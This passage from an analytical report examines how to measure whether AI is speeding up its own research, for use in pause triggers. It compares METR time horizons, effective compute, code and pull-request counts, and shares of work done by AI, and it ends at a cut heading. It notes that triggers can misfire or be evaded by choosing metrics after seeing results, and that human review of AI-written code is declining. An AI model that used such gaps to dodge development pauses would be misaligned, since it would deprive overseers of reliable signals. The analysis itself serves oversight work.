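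METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

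Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but adding them can also shift the ratio of recent to long-run progress. In January, a change of tasks was enough to move that ratio from 1.8 to 2.2. To separate this effect from a real change in pace, an auditor would have to run the baseline models on the new tasks too, but developers withdraw old models, which is one reason METR re-estimated so few of them in January. Very long tasks are also expensive to time, so more of their lengths are likely to be estimates.

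The data can also have gaps. METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and does not promise to cover every important release. In August 2026, its tracker still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a skipped model was the best of its time, the next measured model appears to have made a larger jump after a longer wait.

### Equal ratios of time and equal steps in ability

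A horizon can be a poor scale for ability even when it is an exact number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily on that scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

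The bent curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's straight line did on all 12 measures, although for most individual AIs the improvement was within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's 95 per cent interval. Many AIs in this range date from after GPT-4, so they belong to the baseline of any trigger that starts counting in 2023.

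The effect on a growth rate follows from the chain rule. Let A be an AI's ability and f the curve that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty. At the horizon h, the AI has an even chance, so A = f(log₂ h). Differentiating gives

(log₂ h)′ = A′ / f′(log₂ h).

The horizon grows quickly if ability rises quickly, or if difficulty rises slowly with task length. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of task length up to 16 hours and by half a unit for each doubling after that, while ability rises by one unit every six months.

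| Half-year | Ability gained since the start | Horizon | Doublings in the half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 hours | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 hours | 2 |

A trigger set at twice the baseline fires in the third half-year, even though ability has risen at the same rate throughout. If the relation bent the other way, it would hide a real acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the old relation should hold for tasks longer than those now available, which run to about 30 hours. It might bend because a month-long project consists largely of week-long pieces that are no harder than separate week-long tasks, or because such a project requires planning that shorter tasks never test.

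The method gives each AI an ability score as well as a horizon. Once shifted and rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons, accounting for 99.6 per cent of the variation. METR had fitted one straight line through all the tasks, which smoothed over the flat stretch. Its published horizons may therefore be inaccurate as lengths of time but reasonable as a measure of ability, with each doubling representing about the same gain.

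On this reading, an auditor can still compare two slopes on METR's logarithmic chart. But the metric then resembles the ECI in that its equal steps come from the choice of an S-curve, and "twice the horizon" no longer means twice as much of anything. The match between the two measures was also a coincidence of this set of tasks, and would have failed if the relation between time and difficulty had been less linear.

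Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite another team that found the same for a broad range of paid work. In these areas, a longer time horizon is little help in predicting which tasks an AI can do.

### An S-curve through the same points

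METR's data do not determine the shape of the curve over time either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

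That comparison measures errors in minutes, which favours the S-curve. A 10 per cent error on a horizon of 170 minutes adds 289 to the total of squared errors, while a 50 per cent error on a horizon of 4 minutes adds only 4. The S-curve was fitted to minimise this total, so it fits the newest models closely and is barely affected by the early ones. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve on the same data they used to fit it.

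An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR's older estimates were 94 and 109 minutes for the models released just before and after June 2025, so a curve that was steepest then would level off at roughly 200 minutes. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, though with a 95 per cent interval from 110 to 1,268. By May 2026, METR's estimates had reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks. A plateau at about 200 minutes is no longer credible, though horizons could still level off at a higher value.

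Ge and colleagues also proposed that progress combines several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Training larger models on more text drove the early gains, and training models to reason step by step drove the gains after September 2024. Multiplying the two effects can produce something close to exponential growth until the last technology levels off. In their model, reasoning ability would grow fastest in June 2026, and the task horizon would level off unless another breakthrough followed.

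A single new technique can raise the growth rate for a year or two, and the trigger would fire even if AI had contributed nothing to the research behind that technique. METR sees no evidence of a slowdown and warns that an S-curve fitted only to its rising part is unstable, because small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling a lot.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

Ord likens the time horizon to the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as a system becomes perfectly reliable. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour of human working time, and any failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then e^(−λt), and its 50 per cent horizon is ln(2)/λ. In the table below, the agent's failure rate falls each year by one failure per hundred hours.

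| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95.1% | 13.9 hours | – |
| 1 | 4 | 96.1% | 17.3 hours | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 23.1 hours | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 98.0% | 34.7 hours | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.0% | 69.3 hours | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

The failure rate falls steadily and success on one-hour tasks rises by about a percentage point a year, but the horizon goes to infinity in year 5. A trigger set at twice the first year's growth would fire in year 4. Ord calls this kind of result a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one.

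An AI with an infinite horizon would complete tasks like METR's with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI could solve harder problems or use much less computation. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself help AI systems produce their successors faster, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks they can complete, not how quickly they complete them.

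METR's November tests included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Ord's distinction, since METR reported in the same update that progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check.

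But a steep rise in the horizon could be dangerous. An AI that could finish month-long programming projects without a mistake would speed up AI research considerably, even if people still had to choose the projects. Failure rates also may not fall linearly. If the agent's failure rate halves every year, its horizon doubles every year, and if the horizon later grows faster than that, the failure rate is falling faster too. An auditor who sees the horizon rise sharply should therefore check the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length before concluding that progress has accelerated.

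### Fifty or eighty per cent

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The figures for OpenAI's earlier o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes.

The gap between an agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons depends on how it fails. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon is 3.1 times shorter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) attributes a figure of roughly four to Ord's earlier work on this model. The measured ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and 4.6 for o3, so the constant rate is at best an approximation. One likely reason for the larger gaps is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an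 agent may fail some short ones every time.

At higher reliability levels, estimates of the time horizon depend more on the assumed curve than on the data. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon gives a 99 per cent horizon of about two minutes if the failure rate is constant, but about 30 seconds under METR's S-curve. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort them.

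The gap between the two horizons does not affect a rate-based trigger if their ratio stays constant. In METR's formula, this happens when all models have the same β. METR finds that the long-run trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar. Over short periods they can differ. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose by 0.57 doublings at 50 per cent and 0.32 at 80 per cent, so the step was 1.8 times as large at 50 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that reliability lagged, but a company allowed to choose between the two measures after seeing the results would have considerable room to avoid a pause.

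A larger gap may exist between METR's tasks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the 80 per cent horizon on the staff's tasks grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes the difference to how benchmark tasks are chosen. They have to be tasks a program can check, which requires a clear right answer, and much real work has none.

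If AI performance is improving faster on the benchmark than on real work, a trigger based on METR's horizon could fire when AI's contribution to research had hardly changed. But OpenAI's figures may understate progress. As models improve, staff are likely to give them harder and vaguer assignments of the same length, which would keep the success rate down even if the models were improving quickly. A developer could test this by keeping a fixed sample of past assignments and running each new model on it.

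## Effective compute

Effective compute is the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. It measures what goes into training AI systems, whereas benchmarks, ratings and time horizons measure what the systems can do. Suppose a new model was trained with ten times as much computation as a 2023 model, and its developer could now match the 2023 model's performance with a fifth of the original computation. The new model's effective compute is 50 times as large.

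If C is the computation and A the algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is E = C × A. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum,

ln E = ln C + ln A,

so the growth rates of the two parts add up to the growth rate of the whole.

### Nine times a year and 81 times a year

Anthropic illustrates the doubling in its threshold with an example in which training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. Effective compute then grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so doubling the rate requires about 81-fold growth in a single year. Growth of 18-fold would be twice the usual multiple but only 1.3 times the usual rate.

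Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity, because the second does not necessarily cause the first. In the example, higher productivity speeds up only the algorithmic half of the growth. Even if doubling productivity made algorithms improve twice as fast, algorithmic efficiency would grow ninefold and effective compute 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the baseline rate of progress. Diminishing returns would shrink the effect further. If the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity speeds up overall progress by only a fifth, and doubling the overall rate requires nine times the productivity.

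Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave a much higher baseline. The company estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. It attributed 4.2-fold growth to computation, 2.8-fold to more efficient algorithms and, more informally, threefold to post-training, which covers improvements such as fine-tuning made after a model has learned from its main body of text. Doubling this rate would require roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, and a year of 81-fold growth would be only 1.24 times as fast as the baseline.

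An auditor therefore has to count the same things in both periods. Without post-training, the older baseline is about 12-fold a year. An auditor who included post-training in the current figure but not in the baseline would find a 1.4-fold speed-up even if the rate of progress had not changed.

### Scheduling safety tests

Early versions of Anthropic's policy used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test a model. Under version 2.2, a model needed a full round of tests if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully tested model, or if six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for them. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so both conditions would usually have been met at about the same time.

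The company defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in performance that the baseline model would have gained from K times as much training computation. It said that how to measure this was an open research question. A moderate error matters little for a testing schedule, since a company that mistakes a threefold increase for a fourfold one only tests a little early. It matters more for a rate-based trigger, which compares two growth rates, because an error in either can determine whether development stops.

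### Chips and ideas

Effective compute has a true zero and no ceiling near current values. It could also separate the progress a company gets by spending more on hardware from the progress that comes from better ideas.

A trigger meant to detect AI speeding up its own development should track the efficiency part of effective compute. The table starts from a year in which computation and efficiency both triple, and compares rates on a logarithmic scale.

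| Case | Growth in computation | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Overall rate | Efficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 | 1 |
| Software twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 | 2 |
| Software three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 | 3 |
| Many more chips | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 | 1 |
| Software twice as fast, no extra computation | 1× | 9× | 9× | 1 | 2 |

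A company can double the overall rate by buying enough chips, without any new ideas. But if chips run short just as AI starts to speed up software research, the overall rate may not change. Anthropic's threshold uses the overall rate, with a separate condition about the cause, while Davidson's pause proposal uses software progress alone. In this example, the threefold software speed-up that Davidson considers extremely dangerous coincides with the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

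Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the common simplifying assumption that hardware and software each accounted for half of recent AI progress. But the two are linked. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a company that buys more chips may also find better algorithms sooner.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The most direct method is to compare how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance at different dates. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares this with other fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in language translation and every 25 days in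 the video game Dota, though the estimates for translation and Dota were rougher and covered shorter periods.

Like timing how long progress takes between fixed levels, this method needs only an ordinal scale. But it works only at levels that both the old and the new methods have reached. Nobody has used the old methods to train a model to today's frontier, because it would cost too much, so any estimate for the frontier is an extrapolation.

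Ho and colleagues used their capability scale instead, with the formula

capability = k × ln(computation) + b.

Here k measures how much extra computation helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. The part of the frontier's rise that computation could not explain was attributed to better algorithms. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

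That average hides large differences between the Llama generations.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Annual rise in b | Annual efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

On a logarithmic scale, 20-fold growth is 2.2 times as fast as fourfold growth, so choosing Llama 3.1 over Llama 2 changes the measured pace by more than the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

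An error in k does not cancel out when an auditor compares two periods. Suppose capability rises by 0.5 units in one year and 0.75 in the next, while computation grows 4.1-fold in both. If k is 0.20, efficiency grows threefold in the first year and tenfold in the second, which is a 2.1-fold speed-up on the logarithmic scale. If k is 0.12, efficiency grows 16-fold and then 126-fold, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A trigger set at a twofold speed-up would therefore fire only if k is 0.20. Both speed-ups exceed the 1.5-fold speed-up in capability because the formula attributes all the additional progress to algorithms.

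### Three times a year or sixty

Published estimates of efficiency growth also measure different quantities. A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by about a factor of three each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or an annual factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

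The later sixfold estimate is for the models that were most capable when released. Taking all three Llama generations together, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. For the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate is nine, with a range of 3 to 40.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. The post estimates that this computation fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training.

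| Quantity | Annual factor | Rate relative to 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training efficiency, 2012–23 | 3× | 1 |
| Efficiency of the most capable models | 6× | 1.6 |
| Efficiency of the most efficient models | 9× | 2.0 |
| Catch-up progress, 2023–25 | 16–60× | 2.5–3.7 |

Going from threefold to 16-fold multiplies the slope by ln 16 / ln 3, or about 2.5. An auditor who took the 2024 study as the baseline and MIRI's low figure as the current pace would report that the pace had more than doubled, even if neither quantity had sped up. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, since the figures cover different periods, but the auditor could not tell how much from these numbers.

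Catch-up progress can easily be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can copy what worked. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, which makes the small model seem to need little compute if nobody counts the larger one's training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Catch-up estimates may also be too high if developers have prepared newer models for the benchmarks. These estimates help predict how soon smaller companies will match today's leaders, but a trigger for the leaders themselves needs an estimate of progress at the frontier.

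Even estimates of the same quantity are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that they rely on limited observational data and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

Using a single efficiency multiplier means assuming that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The researchers replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well.

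Most of the newer components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

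Larger training runs explain much of the gap. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it extrapolates to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. A later change in how developers split computation between model size and training text also saves more computation at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and the switch to transformers and this later change made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

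The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the extrapolation is long. But other evidence also suggests that some savings depend on scale more than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale, and multi-query attention, another architectural change, with no gain in training.

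When an algorithm's compute savings grow with scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold for every thousandfold increase in training run size, and that runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Efficiency relative to the LSTM then rises 1.6-fold a year even if nobody improves the transformer, while efficiency relative to the transformer stays the same. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older algorithm is the reference.

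This weakens the case for tracking efficiency separately from hardware. In the same example, a company that doubled the growth rate of its computation, to 17-fold a year, would also double the measured growth rate of its efficiency. A trigger based on efficiency would fire because the company had bought more chips. An auditor could avoid this by always comparing algorithms at the same amount of computation, but an affordable amount may be too small to reveal improvements that matter only in large runs.

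### What the measure leaves out

Much recent progress has come after pre-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training improvement often raised performance in a particular field as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times would. In a note for Forethought, Davidson counts these improvements as software progress, but they are hard to combine into one figure. A method equivalent to five times the compute in mathematics may not help at all in translation, so the total depends on how much weight each field gets.

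Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, also uses computation. If the measure counts only the computation used in pre-training, a developer that moves some of it to reinforcement learning will seem to have found more efficient algorithms.

A similar problem arises when models use more computation to answer questions. For example, a new model might match an old one after a tenth of the training computation but use a hundred times as much per answer. A measure based on training alone would show a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the new model, if heavily used, could need much more computation in total. Learning to use long reasoning well is a real advance, but the gain from simply letting a model reason for longer depends on how much computation its users can afford.

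Epoch AI thinks that better data could account for most software progress, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of the gain from data selection of at most threefold, but considered them too uncertain to include in their totals. The source of progress matters to a trigger aimed at self-acceleration because a company can buy better data, for instance by paying experts to write it. Measured efficiency might then grow faster because of a bigger budget, an effect that separating out hardware was supposed to exclude.

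Some improvements can't sensibly be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface. Forethought points out that nobody has a good way to measure how much progress this was. If no amount of additional pre-training would have given the older model some ability, the efficiency gain for that ability is infinite.

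### From effective compute to capability

A trigger based on effective compute also needs a stable link between effective compute and what models can do. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that continues, doubling the growth rate of effective compute doubles the rate of progress on their scale. If returns diminish, the same doubling has a smaller effect on capability, and the trigger could fire while models were improving no faster than before.

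The slope of the line is uncertain too. With the average k of 0.168, the frontier's rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to 26-fold annual growth in effective compute. The value from Llama 2 gives 16-fold growth, and the value from Llama 3.1 gives 98-fold growth. On a log scale, a year of 81-fold growth could therefore be 1.6 times as fast as the trend or slightly slower.

When an auditor has to derive effective compute from a capability index in this way, a trigger based on the index itself is simpler and avoids the error in k. Converting to effective compute is worthwhile only if the auditor's records of training computation are good enough to separate hardware from software, and the companies hold most of those records.

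## Counts of research output

Research output is easier to observe than effective compute. Anyone can count published papers, and a company can easily count its own code changes or experiments. Counts also pass the scale test, since they have a true zero and no ceiling. Their weakness is that the items counted are not equally important, and one proof can matter a thousand times more than another. AI also makes many kinds of research output easier to produce, so the count can multiply while AI systems improve no faster than before.

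### Monthly counts and running totals

The number of experiments a laboratory finishes in a month is already a rate, so M(t) in the trigger formula should be the running total of experiments, whose slope is the monthly count. If the laboratory finished 100 a month in the baseline period and finishes 200 a month now, its rate of output has doubled.

An auditor who puts the monthly count into the formula by mistake measures how fast the rate of output is changing. If the count rises by 10 every month, from 100 to 110 to 120, its slope is constant and a trigger set at twice the baseline never fires, even though the laboratory's monthly output doubles in ten months. If the count goes from 100 to 101 to 103, its slope doubles and the trigger fires, even though output rises by only 3 per cent.

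The percentage growth of a running total depends on when counting began. A laboratory that publishes a steady 1,200 papers a year doubles its total during 2026 if the count starts in January 2025, but adds only 11 per cent if it starts in January 2017. Percentage growth in the monthly count does not depend on the start date.

### More output for the same progress

For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If each researcher had kept writing the same number of papers, the number of papers per month would have risen more than 18-fold while chips improved at a constant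 growth rate.

In the example below, each doubling of capability takes twice as many papers as the one before.

| Year | Papers a month | Papers needed for one doubling | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,200 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,400 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 4,800 | 1 |
| 3 | 800 | 9,600 | 1 |

A trigger set at twice the output of year 0 fires in year 1 and keeps firing, although progress in doublings never speeds up.

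Cheaper research also changes which projects people take on. Suppose a team runs every experiment worth at least what it costs. Its best idea is worth $1 million, its second-best half as much, its third-best a third as much, and so on. At $100,000 per experiment, the team runs ten, worth $2.9 million in total. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, it runs 100, worth $5.2 million. The count rises tenfold but the value only 1.8-fold, because each of the 90 extra experiments is worth less than the $100,000 it would have cost before.

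### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

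The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because the number of contributing developers also grew. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred, cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. A trigger set at a doubling would therefore have fired on the raw count, but not on the increase they could confidently link to AI.

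Staff who know that managers are counting pull requests could split their work into smaller ones. The records suggest they did not, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The proportion of pull requests that developers later reversed also did not rise. However, He and colleagues caution that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplished. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. If AI introduces a fault and then fixes it, the count rises by two, but the program is no better than if the first change had been correct.

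The unit being counted also changed, because a merged pull request in 2026 had often received less human scrutiny than one in 2024. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger set of pull requests, where human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code showed traces of AI.

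### From lines of code to downloads

Software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and the measured speed-up depends on which stage is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

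| What is counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A trigger set at a doubling would fire on any of the first four counts but neither of the last two. A trigger set at OpenAI's fivefold multiple would fire only on lines of code.

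Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and prepare the release, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage with equal weights, this gives

y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

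where x is the amount of code, h is human effort and y is finished output. With h fixed at 1, doubling the code raises finished output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by 17.3 raises finished output by 26 per cent, and no amount of code can raise it any further.

The bottleneck can also move. If AI learns to review code well, releases could surge while lines of code grow no faster than before, and an auditor who counted only lines would miss the acceleration.

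Even a rise in releases may not mean a rise in useful results. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But new apps' total use in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in books, where language models tripled new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

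### From code to AI progress

These studies cover ordinary software, while a pause trigger concerns AI research, where much of the code is private. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review has become the bottleneck there too.

Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the eightfold rise in code implies for research, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. The discussion of his model includes a limiting case in which researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code must therefore mean either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that researchers now write more code for each result. The second explanation fits the experience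 of one commenter, whose team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Asking researchers how productive they are avoids counting code, but the answers are hard to interpret. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, users of its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. METR itself used benchmark scores to estimate the company's speed-up at 1.9-fold.

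Even if staff productivity could be measured exactly, people would still dispute how it affects overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticises this estimate. The post's guess is that making staff five times as fast would be enough, and it cites a forecasting model that implies about eight times.

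### Shares of work done by AI

Developers also publish the share of their work that AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code above 80 per cent in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Like a benchmark score, a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. It also does not measure how much work gets done.

If people kept writing as much code as before and AI added the rest, an AI share of s would multiply the total by 1/(1 − s). A share of 80 per cent would mean five times as much code, and 90 per cent ten times as much. In practice, AI mostly replaces code that people would have written. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90 per cent while output per developer doubled. The average developer's pull requests without that label must therefore have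 fallen from about 21 a month to about 4.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even wider gap. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers, and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of functions in the programming language Python in the United States. From that share, the formula would give 41 per cent more code, but they estimate that output rose by 3.6 per cent.

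The share also depends on who measures it. *Comprehension Audits* found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of its study, but this is a lower bound because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. If tools start labelling their work more consistently, the detected share will rise even if nobody uses AI more.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to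 26 per cent in August. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and over 90 per cent of the work was already at that level or higher.

The share that Claude leads grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it cannot grow fourfold again because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Its rise also doesn't show how fast research is moving. If a team does 100 tasks a month and gives AI 35 extra chores that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share goes from zero to 26 per cent while the original 100 tasks take as long as ever. The share would also rise if AI took over existing tasks and did them no faster than people.

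A newer model might rate the same task differently than an older one, so an auditor would want the same rater to score both months. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

A share is more useful for a level-based trigger, or for judging whether AI could have caused a speed-up that appears in another metric. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments revisit plans based on slow AI progress if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. If AI takes over half the work, measured in the time people would have needed, and finishes it instantly, the whole job takes half as long. The same calculation for a share of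 26 per cent gives a speed-up of at most 1.35-fold, though the true limit for Anthropic is higher, because Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead.

### Repairing the count

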